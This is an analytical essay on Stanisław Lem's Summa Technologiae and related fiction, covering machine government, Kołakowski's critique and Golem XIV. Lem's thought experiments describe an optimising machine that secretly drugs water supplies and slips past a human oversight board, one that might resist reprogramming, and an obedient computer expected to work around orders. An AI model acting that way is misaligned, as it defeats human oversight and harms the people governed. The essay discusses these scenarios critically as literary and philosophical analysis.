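Lem supposes that once the economy has at last settled down, the machine forecasts a new danger: the population will grow faster than the economy can provide for it.

The average standard of living is roughly output per person. If output grows by 2 per cent a year and the population by 3 per cent, the average person will be about a quarter poorer after thirty years. The designers presumably expected the machine to prevent this by raising output, but it can do so just as well by slowing population growth, which its instructions don't forbid.

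The machine learns of a chemical that does no harm to health but leaves women able to conceive on only a few days a year, and decides to add it to the drinking water. The plan has to be secret, because people who knew about it would drink from rivers and wells instead. Lem calls this kind of government "cryptocracy", and supposes that the designers have guarded against it by making the machine publish every change it intends and giving a human advisory board the power to block changes. The board reads about the plan for the drinking water and stops it.

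Lem expects few cases to be that clear. Usually the board will not know whether to use the brake, and if it uses the brake too often, the machine will not be regulating anything. It is also unclear whose interests the board would represent. His example is President Kennedy's health-care plans, which Congress blocked.

The machine still has its target, so it tries other means. It might get people to marry later, or make small families more profitable. Lem imagines a much more roundabout method if those fail. One medicine prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation, which has no effect on fertility by itself. Another medicine, which men have been taking for baldness, causes a second mutation. When the two mutations combine, they reduce fertility.

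The machine has no information about genes, but among millions of statistical connections it has found that population growth falls where people use the tooth medicine. It reports this to the board, as its program requires. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because the animals aren't also given a treatment for baldness. The board raises no objection, and the machine does everything it can to spread the medicine. In time both mutations become common and the birth rate falls.

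Nobody in this story lied, and the machine published its plans as the rule required. The rule was useless because the machine lacked the fact that mattered.

The genetics weaken Lem's example. He calls both genes recessive, which normally means that a person needs two copies of each. If the mutated version of each gene made up a tenth of its copies in the population, only one person in 10,000 would have the full set. If it made up half, one in 16 would. The birth rate would hardly change for generations, so the machine would have had trouble finding the connection. People with the full set would also have fewer children, so natural selection would work against the plan. And a competent board would compare families that used the medicine with families that didn't, rather than rely on animals.

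Lem admits that the example is crude, but his argument doesn't depend on the genes. Few cars have room for three child seats in the back, and the economists Jordan Nickerson and David Solomon estimated in 2020 that American child seat laws had prevented about 8,000 births in 2017. Legislators intended these laws only to protect children. A machine set to limit population growth could find this connection in the statistics and recommend requiring seats for older children too, and a board that checked only whether the seats were safe would approve the recommendation.

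Lem cites a real precedent in thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it. No machine was involved, so the case doesn't show that electrocracy would be worse than ordinary government. But the harm from thalidomide was an accident, and doctors stopped prescribing the drug when they learned what it did. Lem's machine would promote the tooth medicine *because* of its side effect, since an optimising machine keeps searching for anything that helps it reach its target and will use a side effect as readily as any other means.

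Lem ends with two results that people might notice only after a hundred years. Every sixth child might grow a short tail, as a side effect of prosperity and low unemployment. Or average intelligence might fall, because intelligent people make the machine's work harder and it would try to reduce their number. The second result is more worrying because it would remove the people most likely to notice it.

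Lem shows that such a machine could produce bad results, but not that it must, so he overstates his case when he says he has reduced the idea to absurdity. A board that tracked birth defects, fertility and school results as well as incomes could catch several of his cases. But he is right that the designers could never write a complete list of forbidden results, since someone who remembered to forbid contraceptives in the water would probably not think to forbid tails.

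### Why Lem rejects the Ruler

Lem's "Ruler" is a machine that makes decisions and enforces them. In "Cybernetics and Sociology" he concludes that people could build one but shouldn't.

Lem argues that a regulator can choose only among the states that a system allows. Evolution can make animals bigger or more agile, but it can't make a whale as agile as a flea. If a society treats private ownership as untouchable, the machine may be able to prevent booms and slumps only by force, which Lem compares to putting iron clamps on a collapsing building. If ownership can be changed, the owners of Beer's mill may learn that its brain has decided to nationalise it or to halve their profits.

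People also want more information than a regulator needs to give them. A part of a machine or an organism works perfectly well with only the information it needs for its own task, but citizens want to know how their whole society works and where it is going. The drinking water case shows why a machine might regulate society better if they did not know.

Societies change their aims, too. One generation may want to explore space, and another to redesign the human body. A machine that suited a society at first could later keep steering it toward aims that people had given up. An obvious answer, which Lem doesn't discuss, is to reprogram the machine regularly, much as voters replace a government. That might work, unless the machine treated reprogramming as another disturbance to correct.

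Lem would still use machines for particular economic and administrative tasks, and for models of society on which scientists could try out ideas. People would make the decisions. By the end of the chapter, however, he doubts that this arrangement would keep people in control.

### Advice from No One

The machine in "Doubts and Antinomies" is the Regulator, which only advises. Lem imagines local coordinators of production, trade and research, with others above them for whole countries or continents and a Planetary Coordinator at the top. When the machines disagree about investment or energy, people settle the matter. His argument that those people would not really be in control runs roughly as follows:

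1. A complex civilisation needs regulators that can handle more variables than a human brain can.
2. A ban on such machines would not last, because the economy would need them.
3. People cannot judge the advice of such a machine without the help of another machine.
4. When people overrule the advice, they do worse than if they had followed it.
5. After "several painful lessons", they learn this.
6. So they keep the right to decide but stop using it.

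Lem compares a society steered by such machines with the cave of Polyphemus in the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus tells the giant that his name is No One and then blinds him. When Polyphemus shouts that No One is hurting him, his neighbours leave. In Lem's version, humanity becomes a well-behaved child that listens to No One's good advice. The machines act for people's own good, and because they have no desire for power, there is nobody to resist.

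The claim about complexity compares the machine with a single brain, but millions of people run an economy. Each decides a small part of it, and together they have far more variety than any one of them. Lem knew this, since in *Dialogi* he blamed the failures of planning on moving too many decisions to the centre. A complex society needs a lot of regulation, but it doesn't follow that it needs a central regulator.

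Lem dismisses a ban on machines that people can't check as "pure fiction". Competition between countries partly supports him, because a country that kept such a ban could fall behind one that didn't. But countries sometimes give up efficiency to keep a decision in certain hands. Several keep juries, for example, even though juries are slow and inexpert. Lem had also just argued that society should refuse a Ruler, which makes sense only if society is able to refuse.

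Lem argues that there is no point in building a coordinator unless it handles more variables than a person can, and that no person can then judge its results independently. The human controller therefore asks a second machine. When the two machines agree, the controller is only a messenger who carries tape from one to the other, and when they disagree, he might as well toss a coin.

This is too strict. A machine may be worth building just because it is fast, and some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a railway timetable may be hard to work out, but anyone patient enough can check that it never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at the same time.

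Lem's explanation of why the machines disagree also gives people a better way to choose between them than tossing a coin. He says each machine becomes biased because it gives its own weights to conflicting needs. Suppose one machine recommends a dam and another rejects it because it gives more weight to the farmland that would flood. People can decide how much the farmland matters to them without understanding either machine's calculation. They are helpless only when the machines disagree about what would happen, which is likely to be common when the question is how a policy will affect a society in fifty years.

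The claim that people do worse when they overrule the machine is the hardest to test, because they never see what would have happened if they had followed its advice. If the harvest fails after they reject a farming plan, they can't tell whether it would have failed under the plan too. The machine could calculate the answer, but then people would be relying on it to evaluate its own advice. They also need a standard for what counts as worse, since the tooth medicine was good advice if the standard is average income.

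People might still learn to stop overruling the machine, even if they were quite good at spotting its bad recommendations. Suppose that five of every hundred recommendations are bad. The controllers stop four of the five, but they also wrongly stop a tenth of the other ninety-five. They will overrule the machine thirteen or fourteen times and be wrong nine or ten times. They will learn that overruling is usually a mistake, which is true. But if one of the four bad recommendations would have led to a catastrophe, stopping it may have been worth all the small losses from stopping good ones. The controllers would learn little from this, because the catastrophe didn't happen.

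Officials would have a further reason to give in to the machine, because they could blame it if its advice failed but would probably take the blame themselves if they overruled it and failed. This makes Lem's conclusion quite plausible even without his assumption that the machine's decisions are nearly always better. He says only that humanity *could* end up like this, which is about as much as the argument supports.

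The Regulator still leaves people better off than the Ruler does. If they have only stopped overruling the machine, they can start overruling it again, at least while some of them remember how to run things without it. The comparison with Polyphemus is also slightly misleading, because in Homer "No One" is a false name used by Odysseus, who blinded him. Likewise, somebody has to choose the Regulator's targets and weights, and those people would find it very convenient if everyone believed that no one was responsible.

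### A planet of identical discs

Lem had written about a machine ruler ten years before the *Summa*. In the twenty-fourth voyage of *The Star Diaries*, the space traveller Ijon Tichy visits the Indiots, who submit to a machine because they have so many social and economic problems. The machine's name means roughly "Voluntary Disseminator of Absolute Order", and the initials of its Polish name spell a vulgar word for the backside. It builds a Rainbow Palace and turns the Indiots into identical, lifeless discs. Tichy says he is no Indiot and leaves.

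Wołk (2017), in *Nie być Indiotą. O „Dziennikach gwiazdowych” Stanisława Lema*, dates the story's first printing to the issue of the weekly *Życie Literackie* for 27 December 1953 to 3 January 1954. It appeared there as the twenty-third voyage, and Wołk suggests that Lem matched the number to the year to hint that the story was topical. It became the twenty-fourth voyage in the collection *Sezam* (1954), which went to the typesetters almost exactly a year after Stalin's funeral.

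Wołk finds several allusions to Stalinism. An Indiot who wants a neighbour or a brother to attain perfect order can summon black automata to take him to the palace, much as an informer could denounce someone to the police. The palace resembles the Palace of Culture and Science, then under construction in Warsaw. Yet three censors read the collection and raised no objection. They read it almost entirely as criticism of capitalism, especially American capitalism, and classed it as literature for young people.

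The censors had some excuse. Jarzębski (1983), in *Science fiction a polityka*, says that the story has no clear target, and that the crudely anti-American pieces around it would have encouraged readers to see it as anti-Western too. Later readers, who knew Lem's later work, were more likely to read it as a reckoning with Stalinism. Jarzębski thinks it applies to any ideology whose followers want to arrange people's lives from above.

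Another story in *Sezam*, "Electronic Subversive Ideas Detector", uses an American setting in a similar way. Gajewska (2014), in *Parodie, pastisze i recykling w prozie Stanisława Lema*, considers it the most subversive in the book. Professor Coleman gives a lecture presenting a machine that tests citizens' loyalty. It can ask up to 3,265 questions and looks for disloyal thoughts as well as actions. Coleman gets drunk at the banquet afterwards and wakes up in prison, where the machine starts to interrogate him. Because the story is set in the United States, Lem could describe careers ruined by anonymous accusations, which Poles at the time knew at first hand.

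The Indiots' machine is only a partial precedent for the Ruler. It openly gives people exactly the absolute order they asked for, with a palace that everyone can see, and the fault is in that goal. In the *Summa* the goal is reasonable, and the harm comes from means that neither the people nor the machine understand. That problem is harder because nobody can solve it just by choosing a better goal.

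Lem often wrote about people who try to design a happy society. In the tales of *The Cyberiad*, the robot inventors Trurl and Klapaucius build or improve whole societies, and the attempts end in fiasco. Jarzębski reads such inventors as parodies of politicians. They want a society that will run and repair itself without them, and their recipes are childishly simple, such as making everyone love one another. When an experiment fails, they try to hide the evidence.

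### Planning by computer

When Lem wrote the *Summa*, some economists hoped that computers would make central planning work. Oskar Lange was the most prominent of them in Poland. In the 1930s he had argued against Friedrich Hayek and others that a planning office could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up. In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that a computer could now solve the equations for these prices in less than a second, and he described the market as a pre-electronic calculating device. But he accepted that some economic problems were too complex for any computer.

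Lange's treatise of 1962 was more philosophical. In a passage that Majewski quotes, Lange says that cybernetics can explain how a society develops without appealing to Adam Smith's "invisible hand" or the "spirit of a nation". He adds that under certain conditions any system develops so that disturbances "disappear with time".

Lem was much less confident that disturbances would disappear. A fast computer might well remove the delays he had described in *Dialogi*, but the machine he imagines in the *Summa* has ample capacity and causes a new kind of trouble. It hits its target, which the planners could not do, but by means that nobody would have chosen. Lange's equations could not have revealed this, because a solution that balances supply and demand contains no information about tails.

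Majewski thinks the sections on electrocracy show that the model of society as a homeostat collapses. He argues that disaster follows when a strictly rational machine has to govern irrational people and handle a practically infinite number of variables. He is right about the variables, since Lem insists that the machine's knowledge is always partial. But irrationality has little to do with Lem's cases. People who drink from a well to avoid a secret contraceptive, for example, are behaving sensibly. And although Lem rejects putting a machine in charge of society, he keeps the homeostat model. A few pages later, he still describes civilisation this way and wants scientists to study which rules and prohibitions keep it stable.

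Majewski also says that Lem doesn't seem to have intended a comparison with a centrally planned economy here, though it is hard to avoid making one. The text gives him some support. Beer's mill has private owners, the machine in "The Dangers of Electrocracy" regulates a capitalist society, and the politician who runs into the safety brake is an American president. Lem even suggests that private ownership may be what makes a society impossible to stabilise peacefully, a suggestion Marxist censors would have accepted.

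However, a capitalist setting is poor evidence of what Lem intended, because it had already helped two of his stories past the censors in 1954. Majewski himself thinks fear of censorship was one reason Lem left historical examples out of *Dialogi*. This doesn't prove that Lem hid a criticism of planning in the *Summa*, but in "Doubts and Antinomies" he says openly that countries with different political systems will all need such regulators once their technology is advanced enough. The Planetary Coordinator, which sits above layers of lower offices and decides investment, production and distribution, looks much more like a planning commission than a steel company.

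## What did Polish philosophers object to in 1964 and 1965?

Lem's most prominent Polish critic, the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, objected to the belief that every real human problem has a technical solution. He also thought the *Summa* made it hard to tell facts from fantasies. The philosophers of science who discussed the book in 1965 also argued about black boxes. Someone could accept all these objections and still think machines would one day be more intelligent than people.

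Kołakowski was 37 and taught at the University of Warsaw when his review of the *Summa*, "Informacja i utopia" ("Information and Utopia"), appeared in the November 1964 issue of *Twórczość*, then the leading Polish literary journal. According to Majewski, he praised the book's remarkable intellectual qualities and admitted that he couldn't properly evaluate it. Kolwas (2010), in *Kołakowski i Lem*, a Warsaw master's thesis on the quarrel, writes that Kołakowski was impatient with Lem for mixing solid information with unreal technologies, for thinking no problem was technically insoluble, and for exaggerating what cybernetics could do, especially for culture.

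### Telephones and razor blades

Kołakowski complained that Lem had combined facts and fantasies into "an indistinguishable alloy". In his view, the fantasies seemed as real as plans for a new bridge over the Vistula, and more real than new water filters for Warsaw. He wrote that if Aquinas had treated theology as Lem treated technology, the *Summa Theologiae* would have to discuss adding a fourth person to the Trinity and the prospects for turning people into cherubim.

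He also compared Lem's plans with what Poles could buy. He wrote that people in Poland dreamed of telephones that could reach the suburb of Pruszków from Warsaw without trouble, lifts that ran for weeks without breaking down, glue that glued and "razor blades that actually shave beards".

The joke reflects the Polish economy more than Lem's machines. Razor blades that shaved were on sale in other countries in 1964, so no invention was needed. Lem had described this kind of failure in his account of central planning in *Dialogi*. Still, the joke is a fair reminder that people don't automatically get what engineers know how to make. Lem says little in the *Summa* about who would pay for his amplifiers or maintain them.

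Kołakowski's more serious complaint was that Lem passed from a reliable account of present science to fantasy without marking the border. He had nothing against science fiction, which he thought could show people that seemingly permanent features of their world might have been different. Readers of the *Summa* do need the border marked. For example, when Lem writes that someone has already fed iron to ciliates and steered them with a magnet, readers can't tell that he has probably garbled two of Beer's experiments. Some of his worst errors, like the claim that everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years, are in his calculations rather than his fantasies.

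Lem could answer that he had marked the border in "Dilemmas", where he says he will discuss what follows from premises already known, however unlikely it is to happen. Kolwas explains the disagreement with a distinction from the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Czeżowski, who separated real things from those merely thought of, and counted possible things as real along with things that exist now. In Kolwas's account, Lem treated his future technologies as possible, while Kołakowski treated them as merely thought of.

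It is difficult to say who was right, because Lem gave no dates for most of his technologies. If someone predicts that a machine will write a good novel by 1980, we can check in 1980, but waiting can never refute a prediction that one will do so some day. Showing that the prediction breaks a law of nature could refute it, and Lem does ask whether his proposals break one, but that test is easy to pass. A bridge from Warsaw to New York would pass it too, though a book about such a bridge would not be informative.

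A proposal needs some account of the steps that lead to it, and Lem gave a much fuller account for some of his proposals than for others. For the intelligence amplifier he had Ashby's theory of selection and a few working devices, but for the information farm he admitted that he didn't know where to look for the material. Kołakowski's complaint is therefore much fairer as a criticism of the farm than of the amplifier. It doesn't apply to the information barrier at all, because Lem gave a date for the barrier, which turned out to be wrong.

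Kołakowski also distrusted forecasts for specific dates. When the weekly *Przegląd Kulturalny* asked him to write about the world in ten years, he sent a mocking piece that equated forecasters with fortune-tellers. This was too sweeping. Anyone can forecast quite well how many forty-year-olds there will be in ten years, because nearly all of them are thirty now. Inventions are much harder to forecast, as Lem himself had said.

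### Oars and a sail

Lem never forgave the phrase "brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy". "Scientist" is an adjective here, from scientism, the view that the methods of science can settle every question worth asking. Kołakowski defined the position as the conviction that "there is no real human problem that cannot be solved with technological means". He argued that Lem refused to count a problem as real unless technology could in principle solve it. He noted the many "maybes" and "ifs" in Lem's predictions, and he didn't think Lem expected people to find all the solutions. He also didn't think Lem welcomed everything technical progress would bring, since the *Summa* describes many dangers.

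Lem replied in 1965, in an afterword to the discussion of his book in the philosophical journal *Studia Filozoficzne*. He denied being an apologist for technology, saying he had too many reservations about the forces people had set in motion. He said he was an ideologist of technocracy only in the sense that a person in a dinghy in the middle of the sea is an ideologist of oars, sail and mast, knowing that the journey will end badly without them. He said he kept repeating that the only cure for the effects of technology was another technology because he believed it was true, not because he was enthusiastic about it.

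Lem's shipwreck comparison is a good answer to a charge of enthusiasm, but Kołakowski had already cleared him of that. It is a weaker answer to the charge Kołakowski did make. For someone lost at sea, any land will do, so the only problem is how to reach it. If two islands are within reach and the passengers want different ones, better oars will not settle the argument. The comparison leaves out disagreements like this, which are the kind of problem Kołakowski had in mind.

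The claim that only technology can cure technology is also too strong. In August 1963, while Lem was writing the *Summa*, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It helped that each side had instruments that could detect cheating, but the tests stopped because governments agreed to give them up. Lem himself recommends this kind of restraint when he advises against building the Ruler.

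Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, an article on how readers received the *Summa*, thinks the label was short-sighted because Lem warned against handing power to machines, as he had warned against bureaucracy in *Dialogi*, and so did not support technocracy unconditionally. But by Kołakowski's definition, a person can reject the Ruler and still be a technocrat, if they think some better technique will do the Ruler's job. Leś's argument would be decisive if Kołakowski had meant government by machines. Kolwas reads Lem as wanting social scientists trained in cybernetics to supervise the regulation of society using approximate models. That is close to technocracy in the ordinary sense of rule by experts, although Lem did not think the experts would ever have a final theory.

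### Values that no fact can correct

In his best argument, Kołakowski applied Lem's criticism of metaphysical beliefs to Lem's own account of machine government. Lem held that such beliefs comfort individuals but regulate societies badly, because no new information can disturb them and so believers do not learn from experience. Kołakowski used the term "unconditional values" for both the axioms of a machine that steers a society and the objections that stop people from giving it full power. No observation could correct these values, so by Lem's standard they are metaphysical too and should be just as harmful.

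Lem's example of the children with tails, which he expects to appall his readers, illustrates the argument. The machine has met its target, and no further fact about tails would prove that they are bad. Someone who objects to them is relying on a conviction about what human beings should be like, and would probably keep it whatever the statistics showed. If Lem wants to get rid of convictions that evidence can't correct, he has to give up his reason for rejecting the machine.

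Lem could partly answer this objection, though Kolwas doesn't report that he did. The lamas who pray for rain make a claim about the weather and explain away the facts that contradict it. Someone who says that children shouldn't grow tails makes no prediction, so they have no failed prediction to explain away. Lem can therefore criticise the lamas and keep his own values, which his comparison of moral systems with geometries already allows for.

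But this way out means accepting that some questions, such as what a society should aim at, are real human problems that neither evidence nor technique can decide. That is most of what Kołakowski wanted Lem to admit. He thought Lem had half admitted it already, and called him a philosopher in spite of himself, because Lem professed faith in technology but kept producing dilemmas that only a decision about values could resolve.

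### Consolation by pill

Kołakowski also accused Lem of reducing people's metaphysical needs to physiology and cybernetics. "Belief and Information" offers plenty of support for this charge. Lem treats faith as having a function inside a homeostat. It can help to heal the body, as in his example of the painted warts, and it can bring on a mystical state that the believer may value greatly but gains no information from. Kolwas points out that Lem expected drugs to be able to produce both effects.

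Whether this is an objection depends on what people need. A widow may want her grief to stop, and a drug might do that. She may also want to know whether her husband's life had any point. If the drug makes her stop asking, she still has no answer. Lem could reply that the question has no answer, so she loses nothing when she stops asking it. He may be right, but the drug's success wouldn't show that, because the drug would work equally well if there were an answer.

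Lem's reduction was also less complete than Kołakowski claimed, since Lem did not think that explaining a belief refuted it. He even expected machines to become believers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such beliefs are a human weakness that science will cure.

This complaint reflected Kołakowski's general view of what science can do for philosophy. He distinguished scientific explanation from understanding, which interprets events in the light of what people value. A doctor can explain that a man died of a blocked artery, but his family may still not understand why it had to be him. Kołakowski ended his review by answering the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had asked what remained of philosophy after the results of modern science. His answer was "everything that had been there before."

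This is hard to dispute as a claim about values, but it is false of philosophy as a whole. Immanuel Kant argued in the eighteenth century that people know before any measurement that space obeys Euclid's geometry, and few philosophers could defend this in the same form after Einstein. Philosophers also argued about whether living things needed a special vital force, until biochemists gradually made the question pointless. Kołakowski could say that these were scientific questions all along. But if a question stops being philosophical as soon as science affects it, his answer to Merleau-Ponty is true by definition and cannot help us identify which questions are safe from science.

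### Mejbaum and the black box

The discussion in *Studia Filozoficzne* took place in 1965. Majewski's footnote gives the year as 1991, which must be a misprint, since Lem had already reprinted his afterword in a 1975 collection. Leś and the bibliography in *Stanisław Lem*, an article in *Edukacja Filozoficzna*, list the discussion under the second issue of 1965. Kolwas says that it continued into the third.

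The participants were specialists in the methodology of science, among them Helena Eilstein and Wacław Mejbaum. Lem especially praised Eilstein's contribution. In 1969 she published an essay on his novel *His Master's Voice* under the pseudonym Nelly Pośpieszalska.

Mejbaum attacked the idea of the black box, which Lem could not easily give up because the intelligence amplifier depended on it. Lem wrote that he was astonished by how radical Mejbaum was, and accused him of an almost frontal attack on contemporary cybernetics. This description comes from an opponent and conveys the scale of Mejbaum's attack better than his reasoning.

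A critic of black boxes could cite a strong argument from 1956, when the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite series of tests from outside can identify a machine unless the tester already knows something about what is in it. His proof appeared in *Automata Studies*, the same collection as Ashby's chapter on the intelligence amplifier. Suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and the lamp has lit up at each of a thousand presses. The box may contain only a wire connecting the button to the lamp, or it may also contain a counter that will cut the wire after the thousandth press. The record so far is the same in both cases, and a longer test would rule out only counters set to cut the wire before that test ends.

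This shows that good results are a weaker guarantee than Lem suggests, especially for a machine that has to deal with situations nobody has tested. The tester needs some knowledge of how the machine works inside, which Lem wanted to do without. People may still be able to build black boxes and use them successfully.

The argument also doesn't damage cybernetics as a whole. Ashby introduced the black box as a problem for an engineer, who receives a sealed box with terminals and has to work out as much as possible about its contents. In Lem's version, the users never look inside because they have no need to. Someone could reject Lem's use of the idea and keep Ashby's, so if Mejbaum did attack both, he attacked more than he needed to.

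A dispute about black boxes is about whether people would have good reason to trust a machine they did not understand, not whether the machine could think. Kołakowski's three complaints did not address whether machines could think either, although Lem had described this in "Scientific Myths" as the question philosophers quarrelled over.

According to Leś, Lem wrote his afterword rather like a student defending a thesis. He admitted mistakes and simplifications, and said that he was not a professional in any of the disciplines the book touched on. The afterword was also very long, because he used every objection to develop his ideas further. Leś thinks Lem had hoped that others would argue with him and continue the work, and was disappointed when they corrected his terms and methods instead. In later years Lem often said that the *Summa* had met with no response apart from Kołakowski's review.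 This was untrue, and unfair to the philosophers who had filled a good part of a journal with discussion of the book.

### How much of this was about Marxism?

Kołakowski had been a zealous communist. He joined the party in February 1946, at eighteen, and in the early 1950s he wrote against philosophers whom the party considered bourgeois. He signed an open letter that helped remove the historian of philosophy Władysław Tatarkiewicz from teaching. In a 1953 article he attacked conventionalism, the view that theories are partly a matter of convenience, as an "agent of obscurantism" inside science. He argued that conventionalists were preparing the way for the Church by making science look less certain.

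His essays of the later 1950s earned him the label "revisionist", the party's word for a Marxist who had begun to correct Marx. He was still a party member when he reviewed Lem. The party expelled him two years later, after he criticised the country's rulers in a speech at the university on 21 October 1966. In 1968 he lost his university post and left Poland, eventually settling in Oxford.

Kolwas sees the old polemicist in Kołakowski's review, using the same method of attack but for the other side. In 1953 Kołakowski had defended science against sceptics who made room for religion. By 1964 he was attacking confidence in science to make room for questions that science can't answer. His next books fit this account. In *The Presence of Myth*, which he wrote in 1966 and could publish only in Paris, in 1972, he divided culture into two trunks: a technological one, which extends into science,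 and a mythical one, which gives rise to the metaphysical questions people ask when they face death or pain and find that the world is indifferent to them.

This may well explain why the *Summa* irritated Kołakowski so much, but it doesn't show whether he was right, since the side he changed to may have been the better one. Kolwas also goes too far in concluding that such different outlooks made a real exchange impossible. The argument about unconditional values uses Lem's own standard against his own example, and Lem could have answered it without becoming religious.

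Hardly anything in the review depends on Marxism. A Catholic or an existentialist could have used the same arguments. Kołakowski was no longer an orthodox Marxist by then, and Lem did not write the *Summa* as a Marxist. The quarrel may still have been partly political. The party claimed to know scientifically where history was going, and in 1962 Lange had restated that claim in terms of cybernetics. Readers of *Twórczość* could easily have applied a sneer at "scientist technocracy" to the planners. But the only open criticism of the system that Kolwas and Majewski quote from the review is the joke about lifts and glue.

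### The chapter Lem cut

Lem made one change to the *Summa* in response to Kołakowski. He dropped the chapter "Art and Technology" from every edition after the first. (Kolwas describes it as the last chapter, Majewski as the first.) In it, Lem argued that cybernetics was partly to blame for a crisis in literature. Literature's job had been to describe how people behave, he argued, and cybernetics could now do this better, with exact methods.

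Kołakowski replied that in that case the crisis should have begun with Hippocrates, the Greek physician whose followers wrote medical descriptions of people in the fifth century BC. His reply works only if all rival descriptions are equally threatening. Painters lost no work to anatomy for centuries, but they lost much of the trade in cheap portraits to photographers within a few decades. Lem could have said that cybernetics was more like the camera. The stronger objection is that people don't read *Anna Karenina* to find out what married women in Petersburg are likely to do. Even if a perfect theory of behaviour predicted that Anna would leave her husband, most readers would still want the novel.

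The two men continued the argument in the German press, so Lem left the chapter out. He later told the critic Stanisław Bereś that he regretted it.

### Thirty years later

In June 1991 Lem reopened the dispute with "Thirty Years Later", an article in the popular science monthly *Wiedza i Życie* ("Knowledge and Life"). About half of it is excerpts from the *Summa*. Virtual reality had just become famous, and Lem said it was the phantomatics he had described in 1964 and Kołakowski had dismissed as a fairy tale. He was bitter that others were getting the credit. Leś mentions Lem's complaint that the American writer Howard Rheingold had received a large advance for a book on virtual reality.

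Lem was angrier still that Kołakowski had republished the old review unchanged in 1989, in the collection *In Praise of Inconsistency*, and remarked that Kołakowski was calmly repeating himself. He added some pointed allusions to Kołakowski's communist past, so politics played a more open part in the quarrel than it had in 1964. The complaint about the reprint is unfair, because a collection of old essays is supposed to contain what the author wrote at the time.

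Kołakowski answered in the December issue. He wrote that he had never ruled out progress in making illusions, but had doubted that anyone would make one that people could not tell from reality, and nobody had. Anyone who wanted an erotic encounter with the young Greta Garbo, without the frustrating sense that it was not genuine, would have to wait, he said. He thought that his review had contained more praise than criticism. He also made fun of Lem for presenting himself as a prophet whom the world had overlooked, saying that vanity was common and the art lay in not showing it.

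Lem had a good case on the history. Paisley Livingston, in *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back*, agrees that he clearly anticipated the talk of virtual reality. Lem's evidence that people could already mistake the illusion for the real thing was much weaker. He cited W Industries, a British maker of virtual reality machines, whose employees were not allowed to drive for half an hour after using a driving simulator. This shows that a simulator can upset a person's reactions for a while, but not that the person believes the simulation is real.

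Lem also claimed that technology had invaded philosophy, because if a machine can produce a perfect illusion, nobody can be certain of not being inside one. Kolwas, following the critic Małgorzata Szpakowska, thinks Kołakowski should have admitted that such a machine matters to the theory of knowledge. Kołakowski himself had written that the mere possibility of a deceiving demon is enough to put all knowledge in doubt, and the machine could deceive people in the same way.

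The remark supports Kołakowski. René Descartes described the demon in 1641, and if its mere possibility was enough to justify complete doubt, a machine can't add to that doubt. A machine could, however, change how likely the deception is. Someone who put on a headset an hour ago and can't remember taking it off has a reason for doubt that Descartes never had. This is a new and interesting practical problem, but it doesn't change the philosophical question Descartes raised.

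Lem wrote again in February 1992 and described the *Summa* as a book stuffed with forecasts, though he had told Bereś that his writing made no claim to be forecasting. In 1991 he could claim a crude headset as a modest point in his favour if he had only described what was possible. If he had been making forecasts, he deserved more credit for the headset, but he also had to accept blame for the forecasts that failed.

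Majewski thinks the whole conflict rested on a misunderstanding, because Lem saw only condemnation in a mixed review. Lem did misread the tone, but the two men also disagreed about what technology can settle, and would have disagreed however politely Kołakowski had written. On virtual reality they ended up closer than either of them said. In a piece he collected in a 1996 book, Lem confessed to the sin of triumphalism. He compared his phantomatics to a new Mercedes, and the virtual reality of the day to the steam-driven three-wheeler that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769. Kołakowski was still repeating his old opinion of Lem in an interview published in 2008, two years after Lem's death, and Kolwas complains that Kołakowski had never noticed how sceptical about technology Lem had become.

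## How did Lem revise these ideas after 1964?

Three years before he published the *Summa*, Lem described a machine that would make people superfluous in a short story. Krywak, in *Lymphater's Formula by Stanisław Lem*, dates the story's first printing to 1961, in the collection *The Book of Robots*. The mathematician Ammon Lymphater studies ants and then builds a being he calls "It", which instantly knows everything within its range, and the range keeps growing. Lymphater realises that It makes human civilisation obsolete, so he destroys It. It knows what he intends and is not worried, because sooner or later somebody else will build It again.

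Lem made a similar argument in the *Summa* when he said that a ban on machines people can't check would not last. If the chance that someone repeats Lymphater's discovery is only 1 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so for three centuries is about 5 per cent. But Lymphater has still delayed It by a century on average, which is a long time for the people living through it.

### A strategist that lost interest

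The computer in *Golem XIV* gives its builders a different kind of trouble. Lem published the first part of the book in 1973, in a collection of introductions to books that do not exist, and completed the book in 1981. It is written as an American book from 2047, with a foreword by a scientist who admires the computer, an introduction by a general who doesn't, two of the computer's lectures and an afterword.

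In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the English version of the collection, Lem turns intellectronics into an arms race. In 1986 the United States sets up an Intellectronical Board, with a first-year budget of $19 billion, to build a computer that can plan the country's whole strategy. After 2000 its engineers stop building computers one by one and instead breed them as patterns of symbols in the federal computer network at night, when the load is lowest. They produce sixty-five generations in about ten years.

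This is a large change from the *Summa*, where Lem looked for his materials in biochemistry and feared that breeding a machine would take far too long. Running the process inside a computer removes most of the delay and is much closer to how engineers now train neural networks. Lem doesn't explain how the engineers decided which machines to keep, but the plot suggests that they tested the machines' intelligence and hoped they would also be obedient.

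The general explains how a lesser mind can build a greater one. The builders make only an "embryo", which improves itself once it passes a threshold, as a chain reaction keeps itself going once there is enough uranium. If each splitting atom makes 0.9 others split on average, a chain that starts with one atom dies out after an average of ten atoms have split. If the figure is 1.1, the hundredth generation has nearly 14,000 on average. For a mind, the figure would be the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible. The comparison explains why a long run of failures would not prove the plan hopeless. But it doesn't show that any machine would get above 1 or stay there, since the easy improvements may come first.

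The designers know that such an intelligent machine might disobey. They build obedience into its structure, much as evolution built in the sexual drive, rather than teaching it ethics the way people learn it. Professor Patch warns that the machine may still come to question every principle, and that if it can't oppose an order directly, it will find a way around it. The Board dismisses his warning, and for a while its prototypes behave as intended. One, a computer of "unimpeachable morals", withstands every attempt to subvert it.

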